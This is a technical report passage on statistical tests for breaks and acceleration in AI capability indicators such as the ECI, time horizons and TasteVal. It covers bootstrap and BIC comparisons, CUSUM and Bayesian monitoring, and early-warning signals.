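The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how large the biggest F in a search over break dates tends to be when there is no break. For a line with two coefficients, with the first and last 15% of dates excluded, the biggest F must exceed about 5.9 to be significant at the 5% level. If the date is known in advance and the sample is large, 3.0 is enough. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the theory in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates, which matters when a trend may have sped up and later slowed down.

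These standard tables may not suit AI indicators. They are meant for large samples, and the ECI has 18 records. They also assume that the explanatory variable behaves similarly throughout the sample, as interest rates might, but here it is the calendar date, which always increases. This changes the distribution of the largest F statistic, so testing for a break in a trend requires different critical values.

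The analyst can use a bootstrap to calculate a p-value for the largest F. The analyst fits a single line, draws at random from its residuals (the distances between the scores and the line), and adds them back to the line. The result is an artificial history with realistic noise but no break. The analyst then repeats the entire search for a break on that history and records the largest F. After a few thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest F is at least as large as the real one. A thorough bootstrap for the ECI would also recreate the selection of record-setters, because lucky scores are more likely to set records.

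### Epoch AI's first test

Epoch AI ran an earlier test on data from December 2021 to December 2025. It recalculated the index with looser rules for including old models, which gave 17 record-setters. It then fitted two connected lines, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break between them. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, with the index rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. A similar test on time horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

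To judge whether the second line was worth its extra parameters, Epoch AI used two standard scores, including the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Apart from a constant, it is

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

where S is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. Lower is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second charges ln n for each parameter, which is 2.8 for 17 models. Epoch AI counted two parameters for the single line and four for the broken one, including the break date. BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0, which Epoch AI translates into a Bayes factor of 5.7. In other words, the data favoured the break by 5.7 to 1. Someone who had thought a single line four times as likely beforehand would end up at 1.4 to 1 in favour of a break.

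BIC also counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, although searching thousands of dates gives the broken line more freedom than that. Support for a break is therefore moderate.

Epoch AI also drew 2,000 new datasets from its 17 records, with some models repeated and others missing. The broken line beat the single line on BIC in about 80% of them. This is a bootstrap too, but it does not measure the risk of a false alarm, because a bend that arose by chance in the original data will appear in most of the resampled datasets as well. It shows how much an estimate depends on particular models. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date.

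### Checking the residuals

Residuals can show whether the fit depends on one AI model and whether neighbouring errors are related. When one line is fitted to the 18 records in the September table, GPT-4 lies 9.3 points above it and the next five models all lie below. GPT-4 accounts for more than half of S₁. Without GPT-4, two lines split at o1-mini have slopes of 11.5 and 14.2, and F falls from 53 to 7.1.

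GPT-4 was so far ahead at release that no model beat its score for almost a year. If the data starts with GPT-4, early progress therefore looks very slow. If the data starts after that lull, early progress looks fast, but the slope before the break is then estimated from four models released within four months. Neither starting point gives a good estimate of the earlier pace.

| Data used for the earlier trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
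|---|---|---|---|
| Records from GPT-4, March 2023 to June 2024 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Records from December 2021 to April 2024, lines forced to meet | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Records from Claude 3 Opus, February to June 2024 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 1.2 |

The second row follows the method that Epoch AI used in September 2026, with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The recent pace is nearly the same in every row, and nearly all the disagreement about the size of the acceleration comes from the earlier pace. Epoch AI's longer baseline is the best of the four because it includes progress both before and after GPT-4, but its scores for early models are uncertain because few benchmarks cover them.

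Errors can also be autocorrelated, meaning that when one model scores above the trend line, the next tends to as well. This happens when successive models share a design, or when the index is too high for a whole generation. The Chow test assumes independent errors, so it then overstates the evidence for a break. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, 18 scores estimate an average about as precisely as 6 independent ones. Analysts can allow for this by estimating the correlation, or by resampling runs of neighbouring residuals in the bootstrap.

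After the two-line fit, the correlation between successive ECI errors is close to zero, but with only 18 models, the true correlation could easily be as high as 0.4. Developers also build each model on what they learned from the last, so one lucky discovery can raise all later scores. Capability may therefore drift without returning to any fixed line. Such a series can have long periods of fast or slow growth by chance, and a test that assumes scatter around a line will often wrongly identify these as breaks.

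### Curves without a break

A smoothly accelerating curve can beat a single straight line too, so a good score for two lines does not prove that anything happened on a particular date. Epoch AI's first test left smooth exponential growth out of the comparison. Its report of April 2026 compared eight curves on four indicators: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The eight were

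- a single line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with at most one break
- five smooth curves that accelerate, the fastest of which reaches infinity on a finite date.

To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the oldest part of the data, predicted the scores of later models, and recorded the errors. It then added the next data point and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window validation. Fitting noise doesn't give a flexible curve an advantage in this test, because noise in old scores doesn't help to predict new ones. Epoch AI decided beforehand to rank the curves by their errors over the six months after the fitted data.

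Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models best predicted the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves also predicted each indicator well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Both the separate lines and the smooth curves imply acceleration, so the evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a sharp break.

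A single line best predicted results on WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. The three indicators that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. If such training explains the difference, the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and Epoch AI warns that its test had little power to detect a break.

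Curves that fit the past equally well can also imply very different futures. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fits four growth models to the time-horizon data. The models predict left-out results almost equally well, but their forecasts diverge widely.

### Has the time horizon levelled off?

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed that progress was about to slow down. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models:

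h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Such a curve grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its halfway point, and then flattens. Their fit put the halfway point at 6 June 2025, so the fastest growth was already over.

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by their average squared error in minutes, which was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for an exponential. This comparison favours the sigmoid because they fitted it to minimise squared error in minutes, whereas the exponential minimises squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. The error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the total squared error, while predicting double GPT-3.5's 36-second horizon adds 0.36. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves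 only on the data used to fit them.

Later models provide a better test. The paper does not state the sigmoid's ceiling, but it is twice the value at the halfway point. In Epoch AI's copy of the data, o3 (April 2025) has a horizon of 91 minutes and Grok 4 (July 2025) has one of 110 minutes, so the halfway value must be about 100 minutes and the ceiling about 200. The newest model in the fit, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 162 minutes.

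Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after that model and had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes. This alone did not refute the sigmoid, because the interval ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes. But the 719 minutes that Lewis cites for Opus 4.6 is more than three times the ceiling, and the week-long tasks that Faisal reports are even further above it, so the single sigmoid has failed. Estimates this high are uncertain, partly because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, but even METR's correction of up to 20% is far too small to close the gap.

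Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate curve, in which the horizon is the base model's ability multiplied by the boost from reasoning. Each factor follows its own sigmoid, with halfway points in November 2024 and June 2026. They prove that the product of several staggered sigmoids can look exponential until the last one flattens. Their forecast stays close to a seven-month doubling until July 2026, then levels off. At that pace, the horizon would have grown from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to less than five hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 had already passed that by February 2026, so the levels in this forecast were also too low.

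This does not refute the general idea. Exponential growth may well consist of successive technologies that each level off, in which case it continues only if new ones arrive. Ge and colleagues accept that the fit cannot be used to predict whether they will. The argument reappeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 under a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) grants that no process can grow for ever, but objects to answering forecasts with the slogan that every exponential becomes a sigmoid. The slogan is compatible with almost any forecast unless it comes with a date or a level for the ceiling.

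### TasteVal and the break of December 2025

The clearest recent break comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that measures how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn call this skill experimental research taste. Their eight tasks resemble work at AI companies, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They kept the tasks private to prevent contamination.

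Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two AI agents to separate judgement from programming skill. The Researcher, which is the model under test, describes each experiment in words. The Coder writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Coder was Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, so newer models could not benefit from writing better code. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty models made six attempts at each task, except that two models refused one task. The 24 human experts used the same Coder and budgets, with at least two experts per task. The best human attempt became the baseline.

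The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The second measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores regardless of speed. It is 0 for a deliberately weak solution and 1 for the expert's result.

The compute multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) for Claude Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn tested for a break in trend using the 17 models that were at the frontier when they were released. They fitted lines to the logarithm of the multiplier, trying a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. They then compared the largest F-statistic with the largest ones from 3,000 artificial histories that had no break.

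| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Date with the largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Bootstrap p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months before, 3.0 after | 14.6 months throughout |

The estimated break falls on the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The 95% interval for the doubling time after the break is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which allows for uncertainty about the break date. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled tasks and runs, the break fell on the same date in 48% of the samples and on the release of GPT-5.4, three months later, in another 20%.

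The F of 7.2 for performance would give a p-value of about 0.008 if the analyst had chosen December 2025 in advance. After correcting for the search over dates, the p-value is 0.12, because 12% of the artificial histories produced an F at least as large. The 7.2 also exceeds the critical value of 5.9 in Andrews's table, so with 17 models and a trend, an analyst using the standard table would have declared a break that the bootstrap doesn't support.

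Several checks support the break in the compute multiplier. Forcing the two trend lines to meet gives a doubling time of 2.5 months after the break, so a one-off jump at GPT-5.2 does not explain the faster growth. In all but one of the variations Jaffe and Sherburn tried, at least 91% of the resampled datasets still had a significant break. Leaving out the two newest models reduced the share to 82%.

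Switching references along the scale doesn't explain the break either. The scale uses GPT-4 as the reference for old models, the human experts for later ones and Claude Opus 5.0 for the newest. By the paper's rule, the switches fall in about December 2024 and June 2026, well away from the break. The later doubling time also stays similar when every model is compared directly with the experts.

Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the search with the ECI on the horizontal axis instead of the date. The largest F was again at GPT-5.2, with a p-value of 0.003. Before that model, the compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points, and afterwards every 4.6. Faster general progress alone would not produce this pattern, because models would have moved along the same line more quickly. Something changed in how experimental skill relates to the abilities that the ECI measures, but the test does not identify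 what.

The two measures can disagree because scores rise quickly at first and then flatten. Suppose an expert reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that reaches 1.0 in 20 hours has a compute multiplier of 2, even if it ends at only 1.1. The real results show this pattern, with Opus 5.5 having a compute multiplier of 2.30 but a performance multiplier of 1.14. The claim that AI research skill sped up in December 2025 therefore holds for how fast models reach a given result, but the evidence is too weak to extend it to the quality of their final results.

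The evidence for the break also comes from only eight tasks. Models' scores relative to the expert often vary by orders of magnitude between tasks, which is why the intervals are so wide. All eight tasks have quick, reliable scoring and need only one chip. In a test on four of them, hiding the scoring roughly halved the multipliers of both an older and a newer model. This gave no sign that the growth rate would differ on messier work, but a test of two models on four tasks is weak evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn also don't measure how well models choose which problems to work on, so forecasts that use their doubling time have to assume that this skill improves equally fast.

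### When a test finds no break

A test that gives a p-value of 0.12 may have had too little power to detect a change in trend, so the result does not show that the trend stayed the same. Climate researchers faced this problem after the record heat of 2023, when many people asked whether global warming had begun to surge. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Claudie Beaulieu and co-authors (2024) searched four records of global surface temperature from 1850 to 2023 for changes in the rate of warming. In most of the records, they found none after the 1970s.

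They then calculated how large a change had to be for the test to detect it. Across all four records, the rate of warming would have had to rise by at least 55%. Temperatures vary a great deal from year to year, and one warm year often follows another, so a few hot years at the end of a record are weak evidence about its slope. A smaller surge could have been under way without the test detecting it.

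Analysts can make a rough version of this calculation for AI indicators. If the break date is known, the standard error of the difference between two slopes is

SE = σ √(1/Q₁ + 1/Q₂)

where σ is the typical distance of a score from its line, and Q is the sum of squared distances, in years, between the release dates on one side and their average. A test at the 5% level has 80% power against a change of about three standard errors. In the September 2026 ECI table, σ is 1.17 points, Q₁ is 1.05 and Q₂ is 3.39. The smallest change that the test would reliably detect is therefore about 4 points a year, or half of the 8 points a year that Epoch AI found before 2024.

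Without GPT-4, Q₁ falls to 0.05 because the four remaining early models came out so close together. The smallest detectable change is then about 14 points a year, as large as the entire recent trend. The drop in F from 53 to 7.1 therefore shows that, without GPT-4 or older models, the table holds too little early history to measure the change, not that progress was steady. Neither Epoch AI's result on WeirdML nor Jaffe and Sherburn's on final performance rules out a substantial acceleration until someone calculates the smallest change each could have detected.

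## Detecting a break soon after it happens

An analyst with a finished record can test it for a break once, but someone monitoring an indicator repeats the test whenever a new score arrives. Each repeat increases the overall chance of mistaking noise for a break. Soon after a real break, there is also very little data from after the change. A monitoring method therefore has to keep both false alarms and detection delay low.

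### More looks, more false alarms

A safety team that tests 20 independent indicators at the 5% level has a 64% risk of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold for each indicator to 0.25%, so a change must reach 3.0 standard errors instead of 2.0 to count as a break. AI indicators overlap because most of them are measured on the same models, so the risk is usually below 64%. The overlap also means that five indicators that change trend together are weaker evidence of a break than five independent ones.

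Testing one indicator repeatedly also raises the risk of a false alarm. The statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that an analyst who applies a 5% test to the same accumulating data has an 8% chance of a false alarm after two looks, 14% after five and 25% after twenty. The risk grows more slowly than with separate indicators because each look reuses the old data, but it never stops growing. An analyst who plans five looks can keep the total risk at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at each.

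Monitoring usually has no planned end, so a rule with any fixed chance of a false alarm per reading will eventually give one. Engineers therefore describe a monitoring rule by the average time between false alarms. The monthly test score from the start of the report has a true level of 50 and noise with a standard deviation of 2. A rule that signals whenever a reading exceeds 54 gives a false alarm every 44 months on average. A team that applied it to 20 independent indicators would get one about every two months.

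### CUSUM

The rule of 54 wastes information because it judges each reading alone. Five readings of 53 in a row would be strong evidence of a rise, yet none would set off the alarm. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control in factories. Its formula is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

where xₜ is the new reading, μ is the normal level and k is an allowance for noise. The sum S starts at zero. Each reading adds its excess over μ + k, or subtracts its shortfall, and S never goes below zero, so a long quiet period cannot build up credit that hides a later rise. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h.

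A common choice for k is half the change that matters. To catch a rise of 2 points, the team sets k to 1, so each reading adds its value minus 51 to the running sum. It sets h to 10. In the run below, the true level rises to 52 in month 4.

| Month | Reading | Reading minus 51 | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 48.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 51.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 53.0 | +2.0 | 2.5 |
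| 5 | 51.5 | +0.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 53.5 | +2.5 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 50.5 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 53.0 | +2.0 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 52.5 | +1.5 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 53.5 | +2.5 | 11.0 |

CUSUM signals in month 10, although no reading exceeded 54. It also gives a rough date for the change. The sum was last zero in month 2, which suggests that the rise began in month 3, one month before it actually did.

The next table compares this rule with the two fixed lines from the first section.

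| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a 2-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 54 | 44 months | 6 months |
| One reading above 56 | 741 months | 44 months |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | about 335 months | 8 months |
| CUSUM, h = 10 | about 930 months | 10 months |

With h at 10, CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the line at 56 and catches the rise in less than a quarter of the time. Reducing false alarms still delays detection, but by much less than with the line. Raising h from 8 to 10 nearly triples the time between false alarms and adds only two months of delay. With 20 independent indicators, CUSUM with h at 10 would still give a false alarm about every four years.

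For an indicator with a trend, the analyst replaces μ with the value that the old trend line predicts for that date. The line has to be accurate because CUSUM also accumulates its errors. In the ECI table of September 2026, the recent slope of 14.2 points a year has a standard error of about 0.6. Two years later, the extended line could easily be off by more than a point, about as much as the noise in a single score. CUSUM would eventually signal a change even if the trend had stayed the same, so analysts must refit the line from time to time. If they refit too often, the line adjusts to a real change before the sum grows large enough to signal it.

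### Bayesian online detection

CUSUM gives a yes or a no. Ryan Adams and David MacKay published a method in 2007 that gives a probability instead, and that doesn't need the size of the change in advance. It follows the run length, which is the number of readings since the last change. Before each new reading, the method assumes that a change occurs with a small fixed probability H. Every possible run length has a weight, and a new reading updates the weights as follows:

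run continues: new weight = old weight × (1 − H) × p(reading, given the readings in this run)

new run starts: new weight = H × p(reading, given no earlier readings)

The method then divides each weight by the total so that the weights sum to 1. When a reading fits the current run poorly, weight shifts to shorter runs.

The test score in the earlier example has a level of 50 and noise of 2 points. Suppose that this level is well established, that changes occur once in 50 readings on average, and that the new level after a change is normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. A reading of 56 is then about 18 times as likely after a change as without one. The odds of a change were 1 to 49 before this reading, so the probability rises from 2% to 27%. If the next reading is 55, the probability that a change has occurred within the last two readings rises to 86%. If the next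 reading is 50, it falls to 5%.

To turn this into an alarm, someone picks a probability at which to act. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms, as a lower h does in CUSUM. If the assumptions are correct, a rule that signals at 90% is wrong at most one time in ten. But the probability depends heavily on those assumptions. With H at one in 10 instead of one in 50, the same first reading of 56 would have raised it to 67%. Nobody has a long record of breaks in AI progress to estimate H from, so analysts should report results for several values.

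### How long a doubling takes to show

The delay depends on the noise, the size of the change and how often new models arrive. Suppose the scatter of scores around a capability trend is known to be 1.5 points, a record-setting model comes out every two months, and the old slope is known to be 15 points a year. Progress then speeds up, and the first model on the new trend comes out at once. With the old slope known, the earlier formula for the difference between two slopes shortens to

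SE = σ / √Q

where Q, the sum of squared distances from the average date, now covers only the new releases. After three releases, the dates are 0, 2 and 4 months. The outer two each lie one sixth of a year from the average, so Q is 2/36 and SE is 6.4 points a year. If the slope has doubled from 15 to 30, the change of 15 is 2.4 standard errors.

| Releases since the change | Months | Standard error of the new slope | Slope of 30, in standard errors above 15 | Slope of 22.5, in standard errors above 15 |
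|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

A doubling therefore becomes visible after about four months, and a 50% rise after six to eight. Even 2.4 standard errors is not enough for reliable detection. After three releases, a single test at the 5% level would detect the doubling about two times in three. A team that follows 20 indicators and applies the Bonferroni correction would detect it only one time in four at that point, but three times in four after the fourth release.

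These delay estimates are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the analyst knows the date of the change, the old slope and the noise. It also counts from a model's release, although the developer can start measuring before outsiders can. Anthropic, for example, was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

Analysts can shorten the delay by forcing the new line to start where the old one ended. With three releases, the doubling is then 3.7 standard errors instead of 2.4. However, forcing lines to meet makes a one-off jump appear as extra slope.

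Measuring each model better shortens the detection delay more than adding models does. Q grows with the cube of the time covered, so for a given strength of evidence, halving the noise shortens the delay by more than a third, while doubling the number of releases shortens it by only about a fifth.

### The Rosetta Stone simulation

Ho and colleagues, whose statistical model underlies the ECI, tested detection on artificial data in which they knew the date of the break. In a typical setup, they generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years. The models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and faster after that. The benchmarks became harder at a steady rate throughout. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%.

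The detector used only the benchmark scores. It estimated the models' abilities from them, fitted two connected lines to the leading models' abilities, searched for the break date, and signalled an acceleration if the second slope exceeded the first by a set ratio.

With moderate noise and all models speeding up, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on the delay. When they raised it eightfold, from half the baseline to four times the baseline, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. This is close to the fourfold increase expected from the standard error formula, which implies that the delay should grow with the noise to the power of two thirds. Detection was also 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

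The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference to detection time. A fourfold speed-up was detected only slightly sooner than a doubling or an eightfold one, but in the calculation above, larger changes are detected much sooner. One possible explanation is that noise set off many of the early alarms, which it does equally fast whatever the size of the true change.

The false alarms support this explanation. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, the detector still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one history in five contained a real doubling and the detector caught all of them, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging cases for further investigation, and they describe the method as ad hoc.

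The fixed ratio is probably a weakness because it ignores how much data each slope is based on. With the noise and release schedule assumed above, the slope through two new models would appear to double by chance 12% of the time with no change in the trend. With three models, that falls to about 1%. A detector that also searches for the break date will tend to pick the noisiest short stretch. Dividing the change in slope by its standard error and raising the threshold to allow for the search and repeated testing would address both problems.

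On the real data available in late 2025, the detector placed a break in April 2024, with ability rising by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 units per year after it. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, so it did not count as a detection under their rule. The search was also made more than a year after the break, so the result doesn't show that the detector would have found the change by July 2024.

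### The jolt detector

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes looking for increases in the acceleration of progress. The first derivative of capability is the pace of progress, the second is its acceleration, and the third, which Orban calls the jolt, is the rate at which the acceleration changes. His detector smooths the data, fits a curve, estimates the third derivative, and looks for a positive stretch with the right height, shape and duration.

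In simulations, the method found 95% of jolts when noise was low and 85% when noise was high, while false alarms rose from 5% to 15%. Orban has not tested it on real AI data. Even his case study of AI agents uses simulated scores, and he writes that validation has to wait for suitable long-run records.

The method will be hard to use on existing records because each differentiation amplifies noise. With 1.5 points of noise and a model every two months, an unsmoothed third derivative from four models has a standard error of about 1,450 points per year cubed. The true third derivative would be only 30 if the pace of progress rose from 15 to 30 points a year over one year, with acceleration starting from zero and growing steadily. Smoothing reduces the noise, but it needs many more models and therefore adds delay.

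Every derivative of a growing exponential is positive, so a positive third derivative, which Orban uses to define superexponential growth, also doesn't distinguish it from ordinary exponential growth. A time horizon that doubled every seven months would show a permanent jolt if plotted in minutes, but none if plotted as a logarithm. Two straight lines that meet at a corner, the pattern in most tests of the ECI, have a third derivative of zero on both sides of the corner.

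### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) introduced a measure of acceleration for the company's own models. Anthropic built a private version of the ECI, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI), from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI and ECI values are not comparable because few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones.

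Anthropic takes each model's highest-scoring configuration and keeps only the models that advance its own frontier. It then chooses a break date, fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It does this three times, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the break was placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slope hardly changed, so nearly all of the difference came from the later line, which was fitted to only a few models. Anthropic attributes the bend to human research advances, but the ratio cannot be used to test that explanation.

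Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score depends on relatively few, and a different reasonable selection could raise or lower it. Anthropic describes the ratio as relatively stable when it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, but says in its conclusion that the size of the bend varies significantly with the data and the method.

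The published error bars probably understate this uncertainty. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that covers 95% of the results. Any two selections share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with newly chosen benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread from this procedure is half the true standard error. If the AECI behaves similarly, its error bars should be about twice as wide.

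Anthropic also ran a walk-forward check. It refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. This matters because a ratio of 2 or 4 means little if ordinary releases regularly produced the same figure. Anthropic doesn't report the result. Its trend up to Opus 4.6 contains eight models, so even a check with no false alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 31%.

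### A break at the last data point

The wide range of ratios is what a single high score would produce. Imagine an index that rises by exactly 15 points a year, with a release every two months, until the newest model lands 6 points above the line. An analyst who computes the slope ratio with different break dates gets the following:

| Models on the later line | Later slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
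| 2 | 51 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 33 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 26 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.3 |

Only one model is above the old trend, and the analyst can get almost any ratio by choosing the break date. A real acceleration would also give smaller ratios as the later line included more of the old trend, so the smaller ratios don't prove that the high score was a fluke. One model isn't enough to distinguish between a lucky score, a one-off jump and a faster pace.

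The three explanations predict different results for the next releases. If progress had doubled to 30 points a year, the gap above the old trend line would grow by 2.5 points with each new model.

| Explanation | Newest model | Next release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky score | +6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-off jump | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Doubled pace | +6 | +8.5 | +11 | +13.5 |

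With 1.5 points of noise, the next release is usually enough to show whether a high score was luck. Telling a one-off jump from a doubled pace takes at least two more releases.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, seemed to favour luck or a one-off jump as the explanation for Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier trend. Anthropic compared both models with a line fitted to its earlier frontier models. After a data update, that line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of it, while Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above, within the normal scatter. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos is a separate and more capable class of model. The Opus 4.7 result shows that progress in the Opus class had not yet sped up, but it is weaker evidence about the company's best models.

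Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gives the model 155.5 points, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. The estimate uses only 11 benchmarks, down from 25. Opus 4.8 did not set a record, so the slope ratio did not change. The measure is flawed because it counts only models that set records. A model that falls back to the old trend scores below the current record, so it is excluded and cannot lower the ratio.

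By July 2026, Anthropic had reported scores of 162.1 for Claude Opus 5 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5 (157.3 to 165.4) in the Opus 5 card. Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend. Its score was nominally the highest yet, but the difference from Mythos 5 was well within the error, so Anthropic treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier model and left the ratios unchanged. The company saw no further change of slope but called the picture "not conclusive".

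Three models have scored above the old line, so Mythos Preview's score is unlikely to be luck. But the scores don't show whether Anthropic's progress jumped once or became permanently faster. Even if the pace had doubled in April, the gap to the old line would have widened by only about 4 points by late July, which is roughly the margin of error on a single AECI score.

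## Looking for warning signs before a transition

CUSUM and similar monitoring rules can detect a change only after it has begun. An early warning signal is a statistic that should change beforehand, while the indicator's trend still looks normal. Most of these signals rely on critical slowing down, which means that a system recovers from disturbances more and more slowly as its safety margin shrinks. These signals work well in simulations of slowly changing systems but are much less reliable on historical records. Most measures of AI capability lack the properties that the method requires.

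### Why fluctuations grow and last longer

The most direct way to detect critical slowing down is to disturb a system and time its recovery. Nobody can do that to an ocean current, but small random disturbances hit most systems all the time, and slower recovery changes the fluctuations these disturbances cause.

Let u be the system's distance from its stable state, k its recovery rate and s the size of the noise. In a short time dt, recovery shrinks u by a fraction k·dt, and noise adds a random push with variance s²·dt. Shrinking u by that fraction lowers its variance V by about 2kV·dt, so

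dV/dt = s² − 2kV

The variance stops changing when the two terms are equal:

variance = s²/(2k)

The second statistic is the autocorrelation at lag one, the correlation between each reading and the next. Over one unit of time, recovery shrinks a displacement to e^(−k) of its original size. The noise that arrives in the meantime has nothing to do with where the system started, so

autocorrelation = e^(−k)

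In the tipping equation from the start of the report, k equals 2√m, where m is the safety margin.

| Margin m | Recovery rate k | Variance, in units of s² | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.06 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.0025 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.90 |

When k falls from 1 to 0.2, variance grows fivefold and autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.82. Variance is easier to misread because it also depends on s, the size of the random shocks. If the shocks become 2.2 times as large, variance grows about fivefold with no loss of stability, while autocorrelation stays the same.

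Autocorrelation depends instead on the gap between readings. The same fall in k raises it only from almost zero to 0.14 when readings are ten times further apart, and only from 0.990 to 0.998 when they are a hundred times closer together. The gap therefore has to be roughly as long as the system takes to recover.

### The procedure, and how each step can create a signal

Most studies follow a procedure that Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, applied to ancient climate records:

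1. Remove the trend, leaving the fluctuations around it.
2. Choose a window, often half the length of the record, and slide it along one reading at a time.
3. Calculate the variance and autocorrelation inside each window.
4. Measure how consistently they rise, and compare that rise with what a stable system would produce by chance.

Suppose a monthly indicator has independent noise with a variance of 4, and climbs by 0.1 points a month at first and 0.2 points a month later. If the analyst doesn't remove the trend first, a window of 50 readings has a variance of about 6 early on and 12 later, and its autocorrelation rises from about 0.3 to 0.6. Both warning signals appear, although only the trend has become steeper. Subtracting a straight line from an accelerating curve leaves a milder version of the same error. Subtracting a very flexible curve causes the opposite problem, because it also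 removes the slow fluctuations that carry the signal.

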